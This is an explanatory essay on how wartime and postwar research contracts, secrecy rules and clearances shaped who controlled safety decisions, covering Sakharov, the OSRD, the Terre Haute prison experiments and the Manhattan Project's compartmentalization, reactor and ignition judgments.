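# How research contracts and secrecy rules decide who controls the safety of powerful technology

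## What safety authority is and which contract terms affect it

In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced at a Kremlin meeting that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who designed its hydrogen bombs, was the only person there to object openly. Khrushchev kept to his decision, and Sakharov obeyed and helped prepare the tests, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

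Safety authority is the power to decide how much risk is acceptable and to stop or change work that exceeds it. Khrushchev held this power, rather than Sakharov. When a state pays for research on a dangerous technology, or makes that research secret, it also determines who holds safety authority, sometimes without meaning to. In the United States this question arose with the war research contracts of 1940, and it has since come up over reactors, nuclear weapons, cryptography and, by 2026, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

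Safety authority has four parts, which different people may hold. The first is the power to set the standard, such as the dose of radiation a worker may receive or the test an AI model must pass before release. The second is the power to stop the work. The third is permission to tell outsiders, such as legislators or the press, about a danger. The fourth is the right to be heard before a decision, which is the weakest because the person who decides can ignore the advice.

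Sakharov had some kinds of safety authority, but only at times. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, asked him to write against a new American "clean" bomb. Sakharov calculated that the radioactive carbon from one megaton of such a bomb would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years. His paper came out in 1958, shortly after the Soviet Union had announced a pause in its own tests, so he could warn outsiders when doing so suited the state. In 1961 he could state his views but had no other power. In 1962 he tried to prevent a test that he considered technically needless, and failed. However, AIP credits him with convincing the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal that led to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

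### Contracts, classification and clearance

A research contract is an agreement in which a sponsor pays a university, company or other organization to do research, usually for a fixed time. Its terms cover the work itself and matters such as who owns the results, who may publish them and who pays if something goes wrong.

A classification system is a set of rules officials use to mark information as secret and limit who may see it. American presidents have usually set these rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The orders typically define who may classify information, at what levels, who may have access and how the secrecy ends.

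President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, in 2009, and the Information Security Oversight Office in the National Archives supervises its use. Under the order, information is classified as Confidential if officials could reasonably expect a leak to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if they could expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". The order covers information produced "by or for" the government, so it also applies to contract research.

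To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance (an agency's official finding that the person is eligible), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. This need-to-know rule is the basis of compartmentalization, under which people learn only what their own tasks require. A clearance alone therefore does not let a scientist look into a neighboring project that seems dangerous.

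### Five kinds of term

Few of the contract terms that most affect safety authority mention safety. These terms cover funding and renewal, ownership of results and facilities, secrecy and clearance, liability and indemnity, and the right to appoint or dismiss.

A sponsor can end a line of research by declining to renew the contract, even if no one has found the work unsafe. It can also keep funding work that its own scientists want to stop. Budgets also affect the safety standards that contractors must meet. *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2024), a US Department of Energy contract clause, requires a contractor to revise its safety objectives every year in line with the department's program and budget guidance and submit them for approval.

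The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) note in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that the owner of an asset has the right to decide how to use it. Where the state owns a laboratory and a university or company runs it under contract, the contract sets out this right. The Energy Department and the contractor agree on safety standards before hazardous work begins, and the contracting officer, the official who administers the contract, approves the contractor's safety system. If the contractor fails to correct a violation, or causes substantial harm or imminent danger, the contracting officer may order all or part of the work to stop. The officer then decides when it resumes, and the contractor gets no extra time, fee or damages for the delay. The December 2000 version of these terms for contracts to manage and operate the department's sites has almost the same wording.

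Individual workers can also have the power to stop work. At SLAC, a national laboratory in California, every worker has the authority and the responsibility to do so when conditions threaten imminent danger. But all these rules concern the hazards of carrying out the work, so they give no power to a physicist who thinks a finished weapon would be too dangerous to have.

A sponsor that owns the data can decide whether outsiders see them, even if no official has classified them. Secrecy rules go further, because they bind the scientist personally and can take effect after the research is done. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

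The order does limit what officials may classify. They may not classify information to hide violations of law or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment, nor may they classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Anyone with authorized access may challenge a classification, and agencies must protect challengers from retribution. Appeals go to a panel drawn from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, so a scientist who appeals gets a hearing inside the executive branch. The order leaves the power to warn with the agency. In an emergency that threatens life, the agency's head or a designee may disclose secrets to people without clearance, but the order gives an individual scientist no such right.

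A party that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it and a respectable ground for refusing a risky task. An indemnity, the state's promise to cover a contractor's losses or legal liability, can persuade a company to take on hazardous work it would otherwise decline, but it also weakens the company's financial reason to refuse. Under the Energy Department's clause, a contractor loses time and money whenever the state halts the work, so it has good reason to correct faults early but may also hesitate to draw the state's attention to them.

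A sponsor with the right to appoint or dismiss a laboratory's director, or the members of an advisory committee, can choose who takes part in decisions and whose objections it will hear. In secret work, control over clearances can serve the same purpose. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a refit base for Trident nuclear submarines, lost his job in 1983 because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Navy cited his criminal record, including convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every post at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not move him to another. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. The Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that an outside body cannot determine the acceptable margin of error in judging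 the risk of granting one.

Egan's case concerned the risk that an employee might compromise secrets, not the risk of a technology. But when an agency withdraws the clearance of a scientist on a secret project for security reasons, it also removes whatever objections that scientist was raising, including any about the technology's risks. The scope of the ruling is debatable. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher argued that the case was originally about the meaning of a statute and that officials often cite it to support much broader presidential powers.

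Presidents can also revoke the clearances of people who have left government. In August 2026 the Trump administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, claiming that he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet from Qatar that now serves as Air Force One, as the Associated Press reported in *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026). Kendall denies disclosing classified information. He said he would sue, and accused the administration of revoking critics' clearances in retaliation.

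### Formal and real authority

A contract can give an official the full right to decide while scientists make the decision in practice. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over some of a company's decisions, but its executives often control them. Better information can give a subordinate real authority, because a superior who can always reverse the subordinate's choice will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

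In the simplest form of the model, an official has formal authority and a scientist makes proposals. They face several possible projects, which neither can tell apart at first. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. They then investigate separately. The official has probability E of learning enough to choose alone, and the scientist has probability e of learning enough to make a proposal.

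An informed official picks the project he or she prefers, whatever the scientist recommends. If only the scientist is informed, the official accepts the scientist's proposal, because any other choice would be a guess. This happens with probability (1−E)e, which measures the scientist's real authority. If neither is informed, which has probability (1−E)(1−e), no project goes ahead.

Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.7. The scientist's proposal then prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, although the scientist has no formal authority. The state can reduce this probability in two ways without changing anyone's formal rights. It can compartmentalize the work, so the scientist sees less and e falls to 0.3. Or it can hire its own experts, so E rises to 0.6 while e stays at 0.7.

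| | E | e | Official chooses alone | Scientist's proposal prevails | Neither knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Compartmentalization | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| State hires its own experts | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real laboratory. The scientist loses about as much influence under compartmentalization as with expert staff, but compartmentalization more than doubles the chance that nobody understands the choice (last column), while expert staff halve it.

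The gain from expert staff is probably smaller than in the table, because e depends on E. In the full model, the scientist works harder to learn about the projects when the official is less likely to overrule the result. If, for simplicity, e fell in proportion to 1−E, it would drop from 0.7 to 0.35 once the state had its experts. The proposal would then prevail with probability 0.14, and the chance that neither side knew enough would be 0.26, slightly higher than at the start.

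Formal authority also affects what scientists are willing to pass on. Aghion and Tirole use β for the share of his best outcome that a subordinate can expect when his superior decides. Information helps the superior overrule him, so he gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.7, a scientist gains from sharing only if he expects the official's decision to give him more than 70 percent of what he wants. If their goals are far apart, he is better off keeping quiet, so a state that makes every decision itself may hear less about the dangers. In the basic model, a scientist who holds the formal right to decide can share information without the risk of being overruled, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result holds in every extension of the model.

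Officials who are overloaded or pressed for time investigate less and so approve more of what reaches them. This matters for projects on a wartime schedule, such as the one that led to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. Aghion and Tirole also consider the case where the subordinate starts without approval and the superior can halt the work later, but only at a large loss. The superior then steps in only when letting the work continue would cause a larger loss. A stop-work clause gives the state this kind of power, and officials are less likely to use it the more a program has already spent or promised.

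In the simple model, the official cannot dismiss a scientist who makes unwelcome proposals, the scientist cannot go to the press, and no court or statute constrains either of them. The model also treats ignorance as a state in which nothing happens. In a weapons program that is already running, work continues unless someone with the power to stop it does so, so ignorance allows the risky work to continue. For these reasons, the model fits Sakharov's defeat in 1962 badly. The test went ahead although he was as well informed as anyone. The dispute was domestic and technical and lay within his own field, so he could no longer suppose that the leadership knew something about foreign policy that he did not.

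### Four questions for every case

Information therefore has to be studied together with money and legal rights. Four questions cover all three and apply equally to a physics laboratory in 1940 and an AI company in 2026.

- **Who pays and can stop paying?** The answer depends on whether the researchers have another source of income, since a sponsor's threat to leave means little to a laboratory that can replace the money.
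- **Who may know and speak?** This takes in clearances, compartmentalization and any duty to show a paper to officials before publication. It gives a rough idea of E and e, and of who could warn the public.
- **Who can say no?** Several people may hold this right on paper, so it matters whether anyone used it and whether the work then stopped.
- **Who carries the liability?** Here the terms of any indemnity count, and so does whether the party that would pay for an accident had the right to prevent it.

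## The wartime research contract of the OSRD, 1940–1943

### A civilian agency with access to the president

In June 1940, while Germany was overrunning France, four American science administrators feared that the US military had fallen far behind in military technology. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. James Conant was president of Harvard, Karl Compton was president of MIT, and Frank Jewett led both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences. They wanted civilian scientists to start work on weapons at once, under an agency run by scientists.

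Harry Hopkins, an aide to President Franklin Roosevelt, arranged for Bush to meet the president. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush brought a one-page proposal, the meeting took less than fifteen minutes, and Roosevelt wrote "OK—FDR" on the page. On June 27, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman. Critics called the maneuver "an end run, a grab", and Bush later agreed.

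The committee's legal position helped it move fast. It formally belonged to the Council of National Defense, a dormant cabinet body dating from 1916. Larry Owens (1994) explains in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* that this status gave the committee the power to make contracts and easy access to the president's own funds, so it did not have to ask Congress for money in its first year. Its members were six civilians and one representative each from the Army and the Navy.

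The NDRC had neither the authority nor the funds to develop and produce its inventions, as the Library of Congress's *Technical Reports and Standards* notes. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and made Bush its director. The NDRC became its weapons branch, and a new Committee on Medical Research became its medical branch. Congress took over the funding, but Bush still dealt directly with Roosevelt.

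At its first meeting, in July 1940, the NDRC had decided to contract research out instead of doing it in its own laboratories. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, call this a radical move for its time. Earlier plans for large-scale government funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability. Contracts let the committee use existing laboratories and teams, and spared universities the disruption of losing staff to Washington. They also suited Bush's politics. In a 1947 letter that Owens quotes, he complained of the New Deal's urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight".

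In Britain, civilian war research depended largely on money that came through military channels, according to *Scientists Against Time*, the OSRD's official history (Baxter, 1968). An American physicist under an OSRD contract worked for a university or a company funded by a civilian agency. But he was not entirely free of the Army, because a young scientist who resigned over objections to his project might then have to become a soldier. The OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments for its contractors' employees. In June 1945 the director of MIT's radar laboratory argued for extending its work partly because closing it would release five hundred men under thirty, whose deferments would lapse.

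### The terms of the contract

The OSRD eventually spent about $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts, by Gross and Sampat's count. The NDRC awarded about 1,500 of them and the Committee on Medical Research awarded 570. Roughly 100 contracts funded research on atomic fission. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. A few institutions received much of the money, above all MIT, whose radar laboratory employed more than 4,000 people at its peak.

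The short performance clause required the contractor to investigate a given problem and send in a final report by a certain date. Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary, later wrote that the committee stated the aim in general terms and did not try to dictate the method. Bush defended this looseness in a letter to Senator Harley Kilgore in December 1945. He argued that a research contract cannot contain specifications, competitive bids or restrictions on method, because nobody knows in advance what research will find or cost. Contractors fulfilled the contract by applying their skill and reporting the results, whether or not they solved the problem. A team could therefore report that an idea had failed, or was too dangerous to pursue, and still be paid.

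The same clause left the contractor to manage the ordinary hazards of the work, since an agency that did not prescribe how to make an explosive could not prescribe how to make it safely. The later Energy Department contracts, with their approved safety systems and stop-work orders, give officials far more control over methods than Bush thought workable in a research contract.

Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that the OSRD would extend them if the work went well. A professor with a salaried post could afford to lose a small contract, but a laboratory that had hired hundreds of people for war work could not survive without renewal.

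Work usually began before the contract was signed. The NDRC could review a proposal within a week and send a letter of intent, with the signed contract following weeks or months later. MIT's radar laboratory opened on November 10, 1940, several months before the university and the NDRC settled the contract's terms. In those months, the scientists and their sponsors had to rely on trust for anything the letter did not cover, including risk.

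The OSRD paid contractors on the principle of "no gain, no loss". It covered the direct costs of the research and added an allowance for overhead, meaning buildings, administration and other general expenses. At first the allowance was 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies. The OSRD later lowered the rate for universities that held many contracts. A postwar review of the largest contractors found that about half had received more than their actual overhead, 10 percent had received less and 40 percent had broken even. Despite the principle, many contractors gained and so had a modest financial reason to keep the work going.

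### Patents and the directive of 1942

Companies readily accepted the loose performance clause, but several refused to sign because of the patent clause. Its first version let the NDRC alone decide whether to seek a patent on an invention and who would own it. According to Stewart's later account, the companies complained that the NDRC was asking them to take their best people off company work, at cost, and to contribute know-how that had taken years and large sums to build up. In return, they might lose the right to use their own employees' inventions and see the government license those inventions to competitors.

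After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a new clause, called the long form because of its length. It kept a version of the original, the short form, for contracts in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that built the atomic bomb, included the text of both clauses in a history of its patent work (1946).

| | Long form | Short form |
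|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to seek a patent | The contractor, then the government if the contractor declines | The government's contracting officer |
| Who owns the patent | Whichever of them files for it | Whomever the officer chooses, normally the government |
| What the other party receives | The government gets a free license for defense purposes, or the contractor gets a nonexclusive license | Whatever the officer grants |
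| Main users | Most industrial companies | Large university laboratories, medical research and, after 1942, the atomic project |

The long form also gave the government an option to buy licenses to the contractor's earlier inventions in the same field. The NDRC had wanted its free license to cover every government use, but the companies resisted, and it had to accept a license for defense use only.

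In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed that patents be used as much as possible to control the atomic project. Some early atomic contracts used the long form, which let a company or university own what it invented. Officials renegotiated these contracts to the short form and backdated the change to the day each contract took effect. Gross and Sampat say that this happened once it was apparent that the research might produce a weapon. A contractor that had signed in 1941 expecting to own its inventions in atomic energy thus gave up that right for work it had already done.

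Short contract terms helped the government get such changes. When the kind of work under a contract changed and the Manhattan District wanted a different patent clause, it usually waited until the contract came up for extension. It then made the new clause, applied retroactively, a condition of the extension.

Large companies could still bargain. General Electric at first insisted on keeping title to inventions that were of no importance to the project, though it later accepted the standard clauses in the contracts concerned. The chemical company du Pont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, insisted on having no patent rights there. Roosevelt gave Bush, as director of the OSRD, custody of all the project's patent rights, and Bush kept it after the Army took over the contracts. By the end of 1946 the project's patent lawyers were overseeing 2,424 contracts and subcontracts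 and had approved 2,100 inventions for patent applications, nearly all of which they kept under secrecy orders.

Owning the patents let the government decide who could use atomic inventions, including for civilian power after the war, but did not affect how much radiation a laboratory worker might receive. The project's lawyers wrote indemnities, but those in the patent history cover patent infringement. If a company had no time to check whether a process violated someone's patent, the government agreed to bear the cost of any claim.

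### The Terre Haute prison study

The OSRD could hardly leave risk to the contractor in medical research, because some experiments involved infecting people on purpose. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2011) reconstructed one of these experiments in *"Ethically Impossible"*, a report mainly about later American experiments in Guatemala.

In October 1942 Charles Carpenter of the University of Rochester asked about support for research that would expose people to gonorrhea and then test ways of preventing it. The military case for the research was strong. Joseph Moore chaired the subcommittee on venereal diseases of the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm. He expected about 350,000 new infections in the armed forces, with seven million days of service lost a year. The standard preventive was a silver compound that men had to inject into the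 penis. The services had used it for about thirty years on weak evidence.

Moore passed the question to A. N. Richards, chairman of the Committee on Medical Research. Richards replied that human experiments were "not only desirable but necessary" for many problems of war medicine. He required researchers to use only volunteers, explain the risks fully, and obtain signed waivers of any claim for damages. His letter set the safety standard and placed the liability on the subjects.

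The proposal then went through a long series of approvals. The surgeons general of the Navy and the Public Health Service endorsed it, as did a senior Army medical officer. Moore's subcommittee settled on prisoners as subjects. It had ruled out psychiatric patients because they could not consent, and soldiers because the Army could not spare them from training or keep them from sexual contact for six months. James Paullin, president of the American Medical Association, thought the science valuable but voted against the study because he feared that an unscrupulous lawyer would learn of it and that the waivers would not protect the people involved. Another reviewer worried about public relations. Both men were concerned about the danger to the researchers and their sponsors.

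Bush had doubts about the law too, and consulted Oscar Cox, the assistant solicitor general. Owens notes that Cox's advice as a Treasury lawyer in 1940 had been essential to the NDRC's contracting. Cox and Attorney General Francis Biddle answered that the problem was "not a legal one, but political in nature". They thought that even if the experiments technically broke some local law, a prosecution would be easy to defend against. Bush then asked whether the Academy and the Research Council would accept the risk of a public outcry. Jewett and the council's chairman declined to commit their institutions but gave their personal support. In early March 1943 Bush approved the study. He assigned it to the Public Health Service instead of Carpenter's university team, and it went to the federal penitentiary at Terre Haute, Indiana, which had the best medical facilities.

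James Bennett, the director of the Bureau of Prisons, could have blocked the study because he controlled access to the prisoners. He allowed a payment of $100 and agreed on the condition that nobody promised pardons or shorter sentences, although he expected the parole board to take participation into account. He also told Moore to keep the experiments secret, to protect morale in the prisons rather than to keep information from the enemy. This secrecy kept outsiders from questioning the study while it was under way.

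The consent form used slang as well as medical terms. It described how the doctors would apply the bacteria, warned that modern treatment did not work for everyone and listed its side effects. Volunteers had to be at least 21. John Arras, a member of the commission, told the University of Virginia that the researchers had insisted on genuine volunteers who knew all the risks. That was strict for a period when, according to *Information on Protection of Human Subjects in Research*, researchers often used people in institutions and did not always ask for consent. Even so, the volunteers were prisoners, and at the end each received $100, a certificate and a letter to the parole board. The records do not show whether they knew about the letter beforehand, though Bennett's condition suggests that they did not.

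Work began in September 1943 under John Mahoney of the Public Health Service, with a young colleague, John Cutler, in charge at the prison. 241 prisoners took part. The researchers first needed a reliable way to cause the disease, because otherwise they could not tell whether a preventive had worked or a man would have stayed healthy without it. They tried different strains and concentrations of bacteria, some taken from sex workers whom the local police had arrested, but no method infected the men consistently.

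In February 1944 Mahoney told Moore's subcommittee that more research was unlikely to succeed and asked whether he should stop. The subcommittee told him to continue, saying that such an opportunity would probably not come again without another war. A conference at the prison in April agreed to try one more approach. In June Mahoney reported that he would not continue, and the experiments ended in July.

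Bush and the committees had formal authority over the study, but the way it ended fits Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority. Mahoney knew the results better than his superiors did, and they could delay his decision but not really replace it with their own. He stopped the study because its method had failed. By the commission's account, the risk to the prisoners was not why anyone stopped it.

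Richards's consent rule depended on officials who chose to insist on it, and it did not outlast the OSRD contract. From 1946 to 1948 Cutler directed experiments in Guatemala that Mahoney had helped to plan and a panel under Moore had approved. The researchers exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to venereal diseases without informed consent. The Public Health Service paid for much of this work, and the OSRD had no part in it. The commission concluded that the researchers had less reason in Guatemala to fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which had been major obstacles at Terre Haute.

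### How free the scientists were

Bush described his approach to contractors as "giving a man his head" while agreeing with him on the objectives. The performance clause supports his account of methods, but Gross and Sampat describe the OSRD's priorities as driven mainly by the demands of the armed services. Most of the work was applied research, and liaison officers from the services followed individual projects.

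The armed forces had great influence over which problems counted, but civilians decided which were worth pursuing and how. An idea for a weapon could come from the NDRC's own sections, the services or an Allied government. A section of civilian specialists turned it into a proposal, the committee voted on it at a weekly meeting and Bush made the final decision. He recalled that most of the worthwhile programs began in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. In medicine, most proposals came from the laboratories.

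The early uranium research shows how far civilians could question a project. In 1940, at least two members of the NDRC doubted that the research deserved money. Jewett had a committee of outside physicists review it, and in the spring of 1941 they recommended a much stronger effort, though they expected military use to be years away. That October Bush took the matter to Roosevelt, who told him to proceed. By May 1942 the OSRD was backing five methods of producing material for a bomb. Its project leaders proposed pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work, because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. The doubters had a real hearing, but their recorded objections were about whether the work would help in this war and whether it was the best use of scarce physicists, not about the danger of such a weapon.

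Scientists had less freedom to speak. Security rules limited the exchange of information between NDRC divisions to what the work required. *Science, the Endless Frontier* (Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1945) records that in November 1944 Roosevelt asked Bush how the country could publish its wartime discoveries "with the prior approval of the military authorities". Military officers would therefore decide what the public could read about research that a civilian agency had paid for.

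Owens argues more broadly that Bush's contracts centralized the management of research in Washington and left the work to private contractors, which allowed a fast start but encouraged such arrangements to multiply without control. As a result, the civilian oversight that Bush had hoped to preserve after the war failed. Officials of the Public Health Service, who fought Bush for control of medical research, preferred grants to contracts because grants let investigators change direction and let their peers judge the results. After the war, the National Institutes of Health largely went back to grants.

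Owens's argument is compatible with Bush's claim about freedom of method, but it shows how much that freedom depended on the sponsor. The performance clause did not require a civilian sponsor. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget thought the OSRD owed much of its success to its independence, but a military sponsor could take over a contract without gaining that independence. By the beginning of 1946, about a quarter of the OSRD's final program had passed to the armed services, two-thirds of it to the Navy. The atomic contracts had gone to the Army much earlier, on May 1, 1943.

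## The Army takes over the atomic laboratories, 1942–1945

The leaders of the American atomic program handed it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best keep it secret. They wanted to hide the work from Germany and be able to use the bomb by surprise, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. That September the Army put the program, which became known as the Manhattan Project, under Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon.

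Civilians kept some formal authority over Groves. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (June 1943) described the work as under the general's immediate supervision and the "general direction" of the Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired. Conant, an admiral and another general also sat on the committee. But Groves could see every part of the project and the committee depended largely on his reports, so he held much of the real authority.

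Most members of Congress funded the project without knowing what it was. It at first drew on money that Congress had voted for the Army's engineers. When its leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the fiscal year 1945, they had to tell some members of Congress about it. In February 1944 Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff briefed three leaders of the House, and four senators received the same briefing in June. The legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. A year later Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of waste, insisted on seeing the plants. He and four colleagues toured the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945 and came away satisfied. The few members who knew enough to stop the money were judging whether the Army had spent it well, and nobody had asked them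 to judge how dangerous the work was.

### What compartmentalization did to safety

The OSRD had already compartmentalized its research, and Groves extended the practice to almost everything the project did. Under his rules, employees worked in small teams and could not discuss other teams' work. Plant managers split up blueprints and spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that outsiders could not guess the purpose.

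Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves negotiated one with J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer directed the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Compton, Karl Compton's brother, ran the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons and timetables.

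Groves believed the policy also sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that the policy had delayed the project by eighteen months. His figure is a guess, since the project was never run without the policy, but others shared his complaint. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly over the security rules. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting, though he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

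The policy could also create a danger directly. In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how a colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and saw workers handling large amounts of enriched uranium in solution. Their superiors knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe because it never held that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and so allows a chain reaction with far less. Feynman went to explain. The Los Alamos scientists could not give orders at Oak Ridge, but Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed to let them be told.

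Scientists talked more freely inside Los Alamos. In *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*, Oppenheimer (1943) invited the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference. He wrote that information had been "so highly compartmentalized" that the staff would gain from a long discussion. He later held regular meetings where the scientific staff heard about the whole weapon.

### The Los Alamos contract and the plan for uniforms

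The University of California ran Los Alamos under a contract that the Army and the university concluded in April 1943 and backdated to January. The government paid the costs and protected the university against losses. The university hired staff and bought supplies, but its business officer, Robert Underhill, negotiated the terms without knowing what the laboratory would make. A contractor in that position could not set a limit on risk. (The postwar contract belongs to the next section.)

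Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer agreed. The plan met resistance when Oppenheimer tried to recruit Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi from MIT's radar laboratory. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists feared that a military chain of command was ill suited to scientific decisions. An officer who thought a test unsafe could object but would still have to carry out the order.

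At Oppenheimer's request, Groves and Conant (1943) set out a compromise in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*. The transcript is dated February 25, but the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Secret Letters* describes a signed copy dated February 23. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* quotes the agreement's provision that the laboratory would begin "on a strictly civilian basis". The scientists and engineers would become officers in a second stage, no earlier than January 1, 1944. The Military Policy Committee held ultimate authority, and Oppenheimer was in charge of the science and of secrecy among his civilian staff.

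Bacher came, but he gave Oppenheimer a letter of resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and served as a consultant. The second stage never came, and the scientists remained civilians. They won this concession because the Army could not build the bomb without them and they could leave for other war work.

In July 1943 Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay", calling him absolutely essential, even though Army counterintelligence suspected him of continuing ties to the Communist Party. The radiation laboratory at Berkeley, by contrast, discharged employees whom investigators had identified as passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them.

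### One dollar and an indemnity

Groves wanted du Pont to design, build and run the plutonium plants. The company was reluctant because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War and nobody could say how dangerous a plutonium plant might be. Atomic Archive's *DuPont Joins the Team* records that it agreed to do the work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Du Pont also vowed to leave the bomb business after the war. In return, the government promised to indemnify the company against losses and claims arising from the work.

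With the government's indemnity and only a token fee, du Pont had little financial reason to refuse a risky task and no profit to gain by hurrying. It still had its reputation to lose, and it demanded full charge of the plutonium project at Oak Ridge. The government therefore took on the liability while du Pont controlled the engineering. Du Pont's engineers were generally more cautious than the physicists. Soon after the company joined, the project dropped plans to build the full-scale plant at Oak Ridge, which was uncomfortably close to Knoxville in case of a catastrophe. Planners looked for about 225 square miles of empty land and chose Hanford, in Washington State. They kept everything else at least four miles from the chemical separation plants, and towns and highways several miles farther away.

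### The first reactor

Fermi and his team built the first reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, in the middle of the city. In the fall of 1942, the OSRD's uranium committee had agreed that Argonne, a wooded site outside Chicago, would be safer. Then a labor dispute delayed construction there, and Fermi told Compton that he could run the experiment safely on campus.

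Fermi's confidence rested mainly on delayed neutrons. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases most of its neutrons at once, but a little under one percent appear seconds or even a minute later. A reactor that needs these delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction gains power slowly, so the operators have time to push in neutron-absorbing cadmium rods. Fermi also measured the neutrons as each layer of graphite and uranium was added, so he could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. On December 2, 1942, the reactor ran for a few minutes at about half a watt. Three men stood above it with a cadmium solution, ready to flood it if the rods failed.

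Compton allowed the experiment without asking Robert Hutchins, the university's president. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), he explained that Hutchins could not judge the hazard himself and, for the university's sake, could only have said no, which Compton thought would have been the wrong answer. Compton told Groves and the uranium committee in mid-November, and Groves had misgivings but did not interfere. The scientists thus made the judgment, and their sponsor let it stand, without consulting the university, whose grounds and students were at risk. The university already handled the laboratory's business affairs, according to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*, so its president would normally have been the person to ask.

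The calculation was correct, and the team rebuilt the reactor at Argonne a few months later. But Compton's reasoning would justify leaving anyone likely to refuse out of the decision.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The other judgment was about whether a nuclear explosion could endanger everyone on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

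Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, began comparing the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Teller and Emil Konopinski wrote up the studies in December 1943 and found a safety factor of at least 60, according to *The Trinity Test*, part of a historical study for the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

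Accounts differ on how certain scientists were that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2021) writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that Bethe and Konopinski demonstrated that ignition could not happen. The Department of Energy's *Safety and the Trinity Test* says that scientists dismissed it as unlikely. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in a Los Alamos report of 1946 that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. Although five atomic bombs had exploded by then, they still recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

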